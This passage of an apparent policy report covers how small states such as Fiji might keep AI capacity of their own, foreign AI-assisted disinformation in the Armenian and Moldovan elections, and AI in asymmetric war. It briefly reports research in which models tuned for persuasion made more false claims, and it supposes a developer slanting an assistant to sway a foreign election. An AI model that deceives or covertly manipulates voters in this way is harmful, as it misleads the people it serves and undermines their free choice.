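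The immunity binds only Luxembourg. It would not stop the United States from giving an order to a company whose software Estonia uses there, and it does not protect against hackers or a broken cable. It also depends on Luxembourg keeping its word, although a small, rich state that earns money as a safe place for other people's assets has good reason to keep it.

A weak state could copy this more easily than the EU's law, because it would need only one trustworthy host. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Encryption also suits a backup better than a working AI service, because nobody has to read the files until they are needed. To use the backup, the government would also need working software and staff who had practised starting it from abroad.

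## What a small state can run for itself

A weak state that wants to depend less on foreign AI companies could try to train its own frontier model, or download and run an open-weight one. Training would cost far more than most weak states can raise. Even a country as small as Fiji could run a downloaded model, although it would still need foreign chips and a few people with scarce skills.

### Training a frontier model

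Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's data to put the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars. That covers only the run's chips and electricity. Developers also pay for researchers, experiments and failed attempts, and Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the company's total spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about five times what Fiji's government spends in a year.

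Frontier training costs also grow 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If that trend held, a government with $300 million, enough for a run near today's frontier, would need about $3.7 billion to keep up after two years of preparation.

Even a government with the money would struggle to find the electricity and the people. A 100,000-processor cluster of the kind developers now use would take a large part of the power Fiji uses at peak demand. Woodward and Rogoyski add that the leading laboratories have built up know-how that money alone cannot buy.

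Matching an older model gets cheaper over time, however. Woodward and Rogoyski report that better methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 might cost less than ten million in 2026. A determined small state could therefore match the leading models of a few years ago, but it would rarely have a reason to, because it can usually download a better model for free.

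### Running a downloaded model

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. That fits on a cheap portable disk, but to answer quickly, a computer has to hold the whole model in the fast memory attached to its AI processors. Nvidia's H100, a common processor, has 80 gigabytes, so holding K3 takes 18 of them, and serving many people at once takes more. Moonshot recommends at least 64 processors. The newer Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of about the same size (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*).

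Renting a model would be cheaper. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends and $10 per million that the model produces (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). If each of Fiji's roughly 900,000 people sent the health ministry one complaint a month, and each complaint took 1,000 tokens to read and 2,000 to work through and answer, the year's bill would be about $240,000.

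A cluster of 64 processors might cost $3 million, or $600,000 a year over five years, plus perhaps $450,000 a year for electricity. That is more than four times the rent, before staff costs. The cluster could do far more work than this, so owning one compares better if several ministries share it. But a small government that runs its own large model should think of the extra cost as insurance against a cut-off.

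Most ministries don't need a model as big as K3. A model with 30 to 70 billion parameters can sort complaints or translate letters well enough, and it runs on a single server that costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

### A budget for Fiji

Woodward and Rogoyski list four forms of sovereignty that a state without frontier AI can attain, and give a rough cost for each. The last two columns of the table apply their ranges to Fiji, with the cost of machines spread over five years and one model adapted each year. The governance figure is a guess, because Woodward and Rogoyski describe that cost only as "modest".

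| Form | What the state would have | Their estimate | Fiji, low, per year | Fiji, high, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Its own machines, running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | $4 million | $40 million |
| Data and governance | Control of its data, and legal power to audit the AI in use | Modest | $1 million | $3 million |
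| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | $2 million | $8 million |
| Evaluation and talent | People who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions a year | $10 million | $40 million |
| Total | | | $17 million | $91 million |
| Share of public spending | | | 0.8% | 4.3% |

Fiji could set aside 0.8 percent of its budget if it considered the danger serious, but 4.3 percent would require deep cuts to other services. The estimates also seem to be meant for larger countries. Ten million dollars a year would pay for many more AI specialists than Fiji could recruit. A government of its size could begin with one or two servers and a team of five to ten people for perhaps $2 million a year, about 0.1 percent of its spending.

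That would cover only the most important work, so officials would have to choose. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests keeping some domestic computing power for health care, core administration and national security, and says that governments often overstate how much they need. Limiting domestic computing to these uses would leave a weak state exposed in other areas, but its hospitals and payroll would keep running during a dispute.

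### Staff, power and water

More than half of the low budget goes to staff, and staff are what small islands lack most. Mohamed Shareef, a former technology minister of the Maldives, writes in *The real test of AI governance isn't in Brussels* that data protection authorities in small island states run on one to five technical staff. He adds that a government buying a digital identity system may find only two credible vendors, and that its contract is negligible to a global supplier. On a team of three, one resignation could leave nobody who knows how to restart the server. Higher wages in Australia and New Zealand make resignations likely in the Pacific.

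Electricity is the next problem. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an eight-processor server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Cooling and other losses in a hot climate can bring the total to 1.8 times that. The 64 processors for Kimi K3 would need about 150 kilowatts, which Fiji could easily supply. A cluster of 1,024 processors would need 2.35 megawatts, more than the peak load of the entire grid in Tuvalu's capital. Many small islands also burn imported diesel for much of their power, so a server there depends on fuel shipments as well as chips.

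Water use is no reason for most small states to give up on running their own cluster. Syed and colleagues calculate that a 1,024-processor cluster in the United Arab Emirates, cooled by evaporation, would use 34.3 million litres a year, as much as 940 people using 100 litres a day each. A 64-processor cluster would use a sixteenth of that, and cooling the machines by immersing them in liquid would cut this smaller amount by 98 percent. An atoll that runs out of drinking water in a drought should pay for immersion cooling.

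### What governments have built

CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed sovereign AI projects in 67 countries, up from a single project in January 2023. Ghana, Nepal and Papua New Guinea were among the countries that joined the list in the first half of 2026. Two in five of the 67 countries have only one project.

The money is concentrated in far fewer countries than the projects are. According to CNAS, ten countries account for about 90 percent of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two thirds. Outside the leading group, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These totals combine announced spending with money already spent, so they are a poor measure of what exists. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* finds that many such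 efforts lack clear funding and technical expertise.

More than three fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner. Four fifths of those, or about half of all the projects, involve an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, but this is weak evidence of growing independence because a data centre with no named partner may still run on Nvidia chips.

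Governments also seem to favour the wrong layer. Four fifths of the projects they launched in the first half of 2026 were for infrastructure such as data centres, where American suppliers are hardest to avoid. Only 5 percent were for data, where a weak state has something that foreign companies lack. A well-kept archive of local-language texts will still be useful after a data centre's chips are obsolete, though the data centre is easier to show voters.

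### A Swiss model and a Ugandan one

Switzerland's two federal technology institutes and its national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. They trained 8 and 70 billion parameter versions from scratch, though on Nvidia chips, using text in more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. They also published the weights, training methods and data sources, so another well-equipped team could in principle rebuild the model.

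Apertus performs well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted version does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. That is a modest test, because Llama Scout was never among the strongest models. Still, the canton now has the translator it wanted, one that keeps confidential text out of foreign hands.

Few weak states have Switzerland's universities or its supercomputer, so Uganda is a better guide. Sunbird AI, a non-profit in Kampala, released a model called Sunflower in October 2025. Its engineers built it by further training Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3 on text in 31 Ugandan languages. The larger version has 32 billion parameters and can run on one server. Sunflower translates, summarises and answers questions, and in its developers' own tests it handled most of those languages better than the leading commercial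 models.

A small team could beat much richer companies in Acholi and Lugbara because those companies had little text in either language and little commercial reason to collect more. The advantage may shrink as general models improve. For now, Uganda has a tool that foreign suppliers had not provided and that nobody can withdraw.

A country that builds on a Chinese model can later switch to another. AI Singapore, a national programme, has built versions of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages, on models from Meta, Google and Alibaba in turn. The texts and tests it has collected work with any of these models. CNAS finds that Meta's Llama is still the most common starting point, used in 14 of the 25 national projects that name one, but six countries now use Chinese technology.

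### Open-weight models as insurance

An open-weight model is a useful fallback only if it is good enough to do the work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that a public closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the test questions are public, but eight to ten months where they are secret. One likely reason is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The three-month figure therefore probably understates the gap. Open models trail further in hacking tests, and the laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released.

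Even a ten-month lag matters little for most office work. A government that lost every American closed model tomorrow could switch to open models about as good as the best AI on sale at the start of 2026. Open models used to be a much weaker fallback. In 2023, Meta's open Llama 2 scored little more than half as high as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a composite measure from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

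Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future releases, for example if someone used Chinese models to attack Chinese targets. By Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so a state that lost access to new Chinese models would probably fall at first from about three months behind to about six. The setback would be worse if American developers also stopped releasing open-weight models.

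Companies might stop publishing the weights of their best models, since publishing is a business decision. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand for Kimi K3 exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity so quickly that the company stopped taking new subscribers within three days. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. If Moonshot had all the chips it wanted, it would have less reason to give its best work away. If it stopped publishing, the copies people had already downloaded would fall further behind newer models every month.

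The United States could also make open-weight models harder to use. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, after reports in July 2026 that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, two American industry groups each protested publicly. The first was an association of start-ups. The second, which included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

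An American ban on a model could stop American cloud companies from running it and American websites from distributing it, but could not erase it from a server in Suva. Washington could also make avoiding Chinese models a condition for buying chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and own enough machines to run them. Storing the weights costs almost nothing, so even a state with no machines yet should download the best models now.

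Two weaknesses remain. The processors wear out or become obsolete after several years, and the replacements will almost certainly be American designs. A model that runs on a disconnected server cannot send data back to its maker, but it may repeat its maker's views, such as Beijing's position on Taiwan. A state with three technical staff will struggle to check for this.

### The State Department's objection

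Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (2026) that countries that build their own AI are wasting their money. He imagines forty governments that each promise a national cloud and a national model. Each spends billions duplicating the others' work, in a market too small to support even one of them. By the time they have copied last year's breakthrough, American companies have moved on, and the result is "synchronized mediocrity".

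Helberg would rather see countries specialise. When the world moved to 5G, the United States had no national manufacturer of the core equipment, so it bought from allies and built profitable software and services on top. He wants other countries to treat American AI the same way, through a coalition called Pax Silica in which one partner supplies minerals, another talent and another capital.

His arithmetic is right about frontier models, and few independent analysts disagree. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) calls self-sufficiency a logistical impossibility for most countries. A weak state that spent its money on a rival to Claude or GPT would get an inferior model and have less left for computer security, which Woodward and Rogoyski think is the better purchase for a poor country.

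Helberg judges national AI as a business, but a fallback doesn't have to earn profits. A hospital's emergency generator is useful even though it can't compete with the power company, because it keeps the operating theatre lit. Similarly, a backup model has to keep the tax office and the clinics working until the government finds another supplier. A model a year or two old would do for most of that work.

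The 5G example also shows why the advice suits the United States better than Fiji. The United States could choose between Nordic and South Korean equipment makers, whose home countries relied on it for defence. Fiji has no such leverage over the United States. When Helberg published the essay on 23 June 2026, the American order against Anthropic's newest models still applied, even to close allies.

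A government can settle this argument by testing its fallback, which Woodward and Rogoyski recommend doing regularly. A ministry could turn off its foreign AI service for a day. The fallback is good enough if staff can still do the essential work, and if they can't, it is much better to find out during a test than during a dispute.

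## Influence operations and a people's own choice of government

A country decides who governs it only if its voters can choose without covert manipulation from outside. A government that runs every ministry on its own servers can still face foreign interference in its elections, because voters get much of their news through foreign platforms. Two small former Soviet republics recently faced such interference, Moldova (about 2.4 million people) in September 2025 and Armenia (about 3 million) in June 2026. In both, networks linked to Russia used AI and paid helpers against a ruling party that wanted closer ties with the EU. The ruling party won both times, but that alone does not show that the campaigns had no effect.

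### Persuasion, deception and the law

On 22 May 2026, a fake Euronews report on X claimed that Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, had aggressive cancer and two to three years to live. Sadek's *Armenian election campaign features rampant Russian disinformation* reports that the AI-generated video drew 223,000 views. Six days later, President Trump endorsed Pashinyan on social media.

The American endorsement and the video were both foreign attempts to sway Armenian voters. Armenians knew who had made the endorsement and could allow for American interests, but viewers of the video didn't know who was behind it and couldn't make a similar allowance. An influence operation hides who is speaking, or deceives people about the facts or about how many others share a view. It can do this with true stories, since a thousand fake accounts spreading one still mislead people about how many of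 their neighbours care.

Real people can also pass on deceptive material in good faith. GlobalHye, an Armenian diaspora group in the United States, reposted a video that accused Pashinyan of selling Armenian television to a Turkish company. Fact-checkers thought the video had the characteristics of a Russian operation, but the group was campaigning openly and may have believed the accusation.

International law forbids states from intervening in each other's affairs, but this rule covers less than people often assume. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that intervention is unlawful only if it concerns something a state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion, which the court called "the very essence" of prohibited intervention. The court found that the United States had broken the rule by arming, training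 and financing rebels in Nicaragua, but not by imposing a trade embargo and cutting aid.

An election clearly meets the first condition, but coercion is harder to establish. British and American government lawyers have said that a state acts unlawfully if it hacks another country's electoral system to change the result, since that overrides the voters. A fake video, however, leaves everyone free to vote as they like. Unlike a threat, which the target must notice, deception also works only if it goes undetected.

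Some lawyers therefore read the rule more broadly. Michael Schmitt argues that covert trolling can be coercive because it takes away voters' ability to judge what they are reading. The German government said in 2021 that disinformation could qualify if its scale and effects resembled coercion, for example by inciting riots that seriously disrupted an election. Jens Ohlin prefers to rely on a people's right to self-determination, which does not require coercion.

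Ohlin's approach fits the harm best, but states have not agreed on any of these approaches. Many are wary of a broad rule because it might cover their own foreign broadcasting and grants to activists. Most of the online operations against Armenia and Moldova therefore fall in a legal grey area. Even a clear rule would be hard to enforce. Russia does not accept the court's general jurisdiction, and the United States ignored the judgment in Nicaragua's favour.

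### Why small states are easier targets

A small country has little influence over the platforms its voters use. Moldovan officials told observers from ODIHR (2026), the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, that their small market put them in a weak position to negotiate with social media companies. *Mapping of Election-Related FIMI Enablers and Incentives in the Republic of Moldova*, by Boțan, Culeac and Panainte, cites local experts and regulators who said that the large platforms often treat the country as a low priority and employ few moderators who know its politics and languages.

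Few Moldovan newsrooms can fill the gap, because the country's advertising market is small and its independent outlets rely heavily on foreign donors. Most Moldovans also understand Russian, so Russian material needs no translation. When the government suspended 12 television stations in 2022 and 2023, some viewers moved to Telegram, a messaging service that moderates little of its content.

An influence operation also needs few people to have a noticeable effect in a small country. One operation in Moldova had recruited about 200 people to post for pay by August 2025, or one for every 12,000 residents. An operation targeting the United States would need about 28,000 to match that ratio.

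A small language used to offer some protection against influence operations, because a foreign agency had to find people who could write it. AI has weakened that protection without removing it. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* found Russian words, some with Armenian grammatical endings, in otherwise fluent Armenian sentences on several fake Armenian news sites. The Russian words were probably left over from automated translation.

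### Armenia, June 2026

Several operations targeted Pashinyan at once. Bodnar and N. (2026) describe the main ones in *All operations on Armenia*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that tracks disinformation. Storm-1516, which German intelligence ties to Russian military intelligence, invents scandals, plants them on fake news sites and has influencers on X spread them. It targeted Armenia more than any other country between April 2025 and April 2026. Operation Overload imitates news organisations and celebrities. The Foundation to Battle Injustice, set up by the late Russian mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin, publishes fabricated investigations under its own name.

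AI helped produce both the videos and the articles. In two days in April, Operation Overload produced nine videos urging Armenians not to let Pashinyan win, combining real footage of celebrities with apparently AI-generated voices. *Noise Without Effect*, a study by the research company CheckFirst (Marinier and Châtelet, 2026), identified 56 fake Armenian news sites that published 37,370 articles in seven months, about 95 percent of them duplicates. The operators seem to have copied stories from real Armenian outlets and had a language model rewrite them, with little checking. Six sites published the model's request for a text to rephrase, and one ran a rewritten article accusing Strong Armenia, the main pro-Russian party, of buying votes.

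People distributed much of the material. One X account posted a screenshot that appeared to show someone offering a French user €100 to post a video about Pashinyan, though nobody has confirmed that the screenshot is real. DFRLab also found at least seven accounts from a commercial marketing network that had spread Storm-1516's stories before Hungary's election. It has only moderate confidence that some of the accounts promoting the campaigns against Armenia were paid.

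The audience figures look enormous for a country with 2.5 million registered voters. Two of the audience figures in the table come from NewsGuard, which Sadek cites, and LetsData, which supplied data for *Armenia’s Election*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. Both companies specialise in tracking false or manipulative content.

| Figure | What it counts | Why it says little about Armenian voters |
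|---|---|---|
| 149.5 million views (DFRLab) | 475 posts on X from 15 Storm-1516 campaigns | 91 percent of the posts were in English, and there was only one like, share or other reaction per 850 views |
| 45 million views (NewsGuard) | False Russian claims on 11 platforms, April to November 2025 | The claims appeared in eight languages, and the campaign had not begun |
| 4.7 million views (LetsData) | Nearly 1,000 posts alleging Western interference, in the two months before the vote | Repeat views and bots may inflate it, and it depends on which accounts the company judged malign |
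| 37,370 articles (Marinier and Châtelet) | Output of the 56 fake news sites | Nobody knows how many people read them |

DFRLab concludes that the campaigns on X were probably meant mainly for foreigners and the Armenian diaspora, since only two of the 15 included posts in Armenian. The fake Armenian sites were aimed at a domestic audience, but ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings and Conclusions* (2026) reports that false content from fake accounts "did not feature prominently in the campaign debate".

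Russia also pressured Armenia openly. It restricted imports of Armenian flowers, mineral water and alcohol, and said on 27 May that it would revise the terms on which it sold Armenia gas and oil products. President Putin compared the risks of Armenia's move towards the EU with what had happened to Ukraine. Because this pressure was public, it tested whether Armenia could survive refusing a stronger power more than whether its voters could make up their own minds.

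The EU helped Armenia with both problems. At the government's request, it sent experts to counter cyberthreats, and three days before the vote it promised more than €50 million to offset the trade restrictions. Pashinyan's party, Civil Contract, won 49.85 percent of the vote and kept its majority. Strong Armenia came second with 23.2 percent.

### Moldova, September 2025

Paid locals played a larger part in Moldova. Reporters from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper *Ziarul de Gardă* joined a secret operation by posing as activists, and DFRLab's *Paid to post* analysed its accounts. Russian-speaking managers trained recruits on Telegram, held calls every night at eight and set daily quotas of posts and comments. Recruits sent links to their work to a Telegram bot, which logged them so the managers could calculate pay. The managers admitted misspelling some hashtags to track how far the messages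 spread.

The BBC's reporter was offered about $170 a month, so 200 recruits at that rate would have cost only $34,000 a month. DFRLab counted 253 fake accounts and 28,708 posts, with 55.4 million views. That is about 23 views for every resident of Moldova, but the count includes repeat views and views from outside the country, and the recruits were told to watch for and boost each other's posts.

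The G7 Rapid Response Mechanism, through which the G7 countries track foreign interference, monitored the election in consultation with the Moldovan government and found more than 450 pieces of manipulative content. Operation Undercut, which used AI-generated voices and images, published a great deal but attracted little attention. X removed its accounts on 22 September, but the operation had new ones within a day. Storm-1516 produced less but reached far more people. The English version of one of its videos, supposedly of someone destroying ballots cast for the opposition, had at least five million views, which again suggests an audience largely outside Moldova.

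Estimates of Russian spending differ even more than estimates of views. President Maia Sandu said before the vote that Russia was preparing to spend €100 million in cryptocurrency. In the case against one party, Heart of Moldova, the intelligence service alleged about €1.2 million in illegal funding. The Supreme Court found this plausible enough for a temporary order, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. Sandu's figure may be right, but it came from one side in the contest.

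Moldova's best defence may have been ordinary police work. Between July and October, the authorities carried out 848 searches and detained 122 people over electoral corruption and illegal money. ODIHR reports that many people thought the new, stricter penalties strongly deterred vote-buying. The EU also sent election-security missions, but Culeac writes in *Moldovan Parliamentary Elections* that Western help strengthened the belief among pro-Russian Moldovans that the West was running their country's politics. This concession is more telling because Culeac is sympathetic to the government's approach and used to run the Soros Foundation in Moldova.

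Sandu's Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) won 55 of the 101 seats, down from 61. It took about 43 percent of the vote inside Moldova but 79 percent of the 278,000 votes cast abroad.

### Did the operations change votes?

CheckFirst's title, *Noise Without Effect*, is stronger than the evidence supports. Marinier and Châtelet counted articles and recorded what TikTok and YouTube recommended to logged-out users in Paris. These data are good evidence of noise, but they cannot show whether anyone in Armenia changed their vote. Pashinyan's victory cannot show this either, because he might have won by more without the influence operation.

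RUSI argues that the campaign may have done lasting damage. A Russian newspaper reported in April that the Kremlin aimed to rebuild a pro-Russian bloc in Armenian politics, not necessarily to defeat Pashinyan. Strong Armenia, founded only in 2025, then won about twice the vote share pollsters had predicted. RUSI admits that the cause is hard to prove but considers it a realistic possibility that Russian interference contributed.

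The election result only weakly supports that argument. A May poll that Sadek cites put Civil Contract at 32 percent, with about 23 percent of voters undecided, and the party won nearly 50 percent. If polls understated both parties, Russian interference isn't necessary to explain Strong Armenia's surprise result. RUSI also counts Civil Contract's loss of a constitutional majority as part of the damage, but ODIHR records that the party held only 69 of 107 seats before the election, already short of two thirds.

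Good Authority's *Despite Russian meddling, Moldova’s pro-Europe party wins a majority* (2025) reports a survey of 739 people in Moldova. Frequent users of TikTok, Telegram or the Russian network VKontakte were more likely to support pro-Russian parties, but only if they were over 40. The researchers accounted for language, education and region. The survey cannot show whether using these platforms led people to support pro-Russian parties, because people who already favour Russia may spend more time where they find Russian views.

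To get a valid measure of an influence operation's effect, researchers would need to know which voters saw the material and compare them with similar voters who by chance did not. They would have to record how both groups voted, or at least how they intended to vote before and after the exposure, and check months later whether any change had lasted. A platform could do this by hiding a known operation's posts from a randomly chosen group of users and surveying both groups. To study longer-term damage, researchers would also need to ask people whether they trusted the vote count and would accept losing.

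Such a study would need about 39,000 people in each group to reliably detect a one-point change in a party's support. A change that small can still matter, since Moldova's 2024 referendum on joining the EU passed by fewer than 11,000 votes.

One of the better studies covers the 2016 American election. Eady and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,500 Twitter users and identified which of them could have seen posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and they found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes. This makes a large effect from those posts unlikely, but the sample was far too small to rule out an effect of about one percentage point.

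### Experiments on AI persuasion

Experiments show that AI can change people's minds when they agree to talk to it. Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The most persuasive set-up moved participants by about 16 points on average, and those who had initially disagreed by 26. In the conversations the researchers followed up, more than a third of the effect remained a month later.

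Tailoring arguments to each person did little to make the models more persuasive. They became more persuasive when they made more factual claims, but those claims were also more often false. Extra training for persuasion made a small open-weight model about as convincing as a much larger commercial one, so an influence operation would not need a frontier model or any American company's permission.

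In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion in real elections by having participants talk with a model that argued for one of the leading candidates.

| Election | Participants | Average shift among opposing voters |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris; 1.5 points towards Donald Trump |
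| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

These are large effects for political persuasion, and newer models may do better. But the participants were paid to take part, and they concentrated for several minutes without interruption from the other side. They then answered a survey rather than casting a vote weeks later. Most of the material in Armenia and Moldova was short videos and posts that people could scroll past, whereas the experiments were more like a visit from a skilled canvasser.

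Getting people to listen is the main obstacle. If a chatbot moved people by ten points but only 2 percent of voters talked to it, the average shift across all voters would be 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues (2025) accounted for this and estimated that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaign methods. They also judged that ordinary methods were still much easier to scale.

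That obstacle would disappear if a developer, or a government that could give it orders, slanted an AI assistant that voters already used. There is no well-documented case of a developer doing this to swing a foreign election. But slanting an assistant that most people in a small country used would be more dangerous than any network of fake news sites.

### Western and domestic manipulation

Western governments have also run covert campaigns in weaker states. Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had used at least 300 fake accounts on X to turn Filipinos against China's Covid vaccine. The campaign began in 2020, when the Philippines had little prospect of getting other vaccines. Before the Central African Republic's election in December 2020, Facebook removed competing networks of fake accounts. It linked one network to people associated with the French military and the others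 to Russia.

Open and secret interference in elections is also much older than AI. The political scientist Dov Levin counted 117 attempts by the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia to help one side in a foreign election between 1946 and 2000, 81 of them by the United States. He estimated that these interventions raised the favoured side's vote by about three percentage points on average. They included money, threats and promises of aid, so his estimate can't be used to predict the effect of fake videos.

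Armenian and Moldovan politicians also made their own elections less fair. In Armenia, ODIHR found that public television clearly favoured the ruling party, and heard credible reports of pressure on voters to attend its rallies. Some candidates also spread manipulative AI-generated content about their opponents. Moldova's government announced payments of €51 to each of 295,000 school students shortly before the election period, and used public money to promote pro-European policies. Foreign interference does not excuse any of this, and a government can easily use it to dismiss complaints.

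Moldova opened only two polling stations in Russia, compared with 75 in Italy, according to BISI's *Beyond External Interference*. Official records show about 78,000 Moldovans in Russia and just over 100,000 in Italy. Moldova may have had good security reasons to open few stations in Russia, but the difference is far greater than the difference in population.

### When defending an election limits the choice

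Romania, an EU member with about 19 million people, went furthest by annulling an entire presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist whom most polls had put in single figures, won the first round on 24 November 2024 with 23 percent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending. Intelligence documents released ten days later described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active shortly before the vote, and a supporter who had paid TikTok users $381,000. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round.

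The documents gave good reason to suspect illegal campaigning, but did not prove that Russia had organised it. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that money from the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for one of the TikTok campaigns that boosted Georgescu. The party denied intending to help him. If the report is right, part of what looked like a foreign operation began in Romania, perhaps by accident.

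The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should annul elections only in exceptional circumstances and should not rely on secret intelligence alone. It also said judges would find it hard to prove that online campaigning had changed a result, a difficulty researchers share. In March, the authorities barred Georgescu, who had placed first in the annulled vote, from the new election. The centrist Nicușor Dan won it in May with about 54 percent of the vote.

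Moldova's authorities acted only two days before the vote. On 26 September 2025, the electoral commission removed Heart of Moldova's candidates from the main opposition bloc's list and cancelled the registration of another party, Moldova Mare. Moldova Mare lost its final appeal on election day, a few hours before the polls closed. ODIHR found that this timing limited both parties' right to seek an effective remedy, contrary to international standards.

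The evidence against the two parties was more specific than the evidence in Romania's case, because it concerned illegal money and vote-buying and did not depend on whether TikTok videos had changed anyone's mind. The opposition bloc also stayed on the ballot and won 24 percent. But even if Moldova Mare had won its appeal that afternoon, most of its supporters would already have voted for someone else or stayed at home. Promo-LEX's *Summary statement of findings and conclusions on the September 28 parliamentary elections* reports that only 33 of Moldova's 66 registered parties were eligible to compete.

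Moldova treated a third party, Democracy at Home, less harshly. Acting on election-day complaints, the commission found illegal and undeclared financing serious enough to justify removing the party. It withdrew the party's public funding instead and left the decision on its seats to the Constitutional Court, which confirmed them. Punishing a party after the vote leaves time for a proper appeal, but a party that has won power illegally may then be hard to remove.

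Armenia faced a similar decision two days before its election, when a small party asked the electoral commission to deregister Strong Armenia for alleged vote-buying, overspending and other offences. Pashinyan had called for its removal in a televised debate the night before. The commission heard both sides in public and unanimously rejected the request because none of the allegations had been substantiated. But the authorities had already charged many of Strong Armenia's supporters and opened criminal investigations into some of its candidates, including the leading one. In most provinces, ODIHR's observers received reports of a climate of fear, in which opposition activists faced intimidation, investigation or detention.

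## AI in war and cyberattack against weaker states

A strong state that cannot sway a weaker country's voters can still bomb it or break into its computers. The weaker side has often held out against such pressure. If AI makes force cheaper, strong states will have less reason to hold back, and weak states will find it harder to survive refusing their demands.

### Why the weaker side often wins

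France lost in Algeria and the United States lost in Vietnam despite having far more military power than their opponents. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, explains these defeats by what each side had at stake. The Algerians and Vietnamese could not invade France or America, so the war was total for them and limited for the stronger side. American forces in Vietnam never exceeded 0.25 percent of the American population. The United States had many more men, but domestic politics kept it from sending them.

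In Algiers, the French army destroyed the rebels' network, partly by torture, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still gave up within four years. Mack thinks the French turned against the war mainly because it was hurting France, and less because it was hurting Algerians.

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that strong states often fight as if their survival were at stake, and that Mack's theory does not explain why some of these wars end quickly. He instead explains the outcomes by strategy, which can be direct, targeting the enemy's armed forces, or indirect, using guerrilla war or attacks on civilians to undermine the enemy's will to fight.

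To test this, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces and halved the stronger side's total, since a great power has other commitments. He then kept the wars in which the stronger side was still at least five times as powerful. In Vietnam the ratio was about 50 to 1.

The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of these wars between 1800 and 1998. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76 percent of the time. When the strategies differed, the weaker side won 63 percent of the time, and the wars lasted almost five years on average instead of less than three. The weaker side's share of victories also rose from 12 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 51 percent in the second half of the twentieth, according to figures from his later book given in the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013).

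These numbers make weak states look safer than they are. Arreguín-Toft counts stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and many of the winners were rebel movements, not governments. The data also leave out every weak state that gave in without a fight. And winning by guerrilla war is terrible for the weaker side, because its fighters leave their farms and families under enemy control.

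### What AI could change

| What has helped the weaker side | What AI could change | What AI may leave as it is |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's public tires of casualties | Drones and other remote weapons put fewer of its soldiers at risk | Voters also dislike high prices and long wars |
| Fighters can hide | Software can search far more images and intercepted messages than people can | Fighters who live among civilians look like civilians |
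| Delay favours the defender | Staff can choose and approve targets faster | A government can lose its bases and still refuse to give in |
| An occupier needs the population's cooperation | Cameras and phone data could let fewer troops watch a city | Soldiers still have to hold the ground, where local people can attack them |

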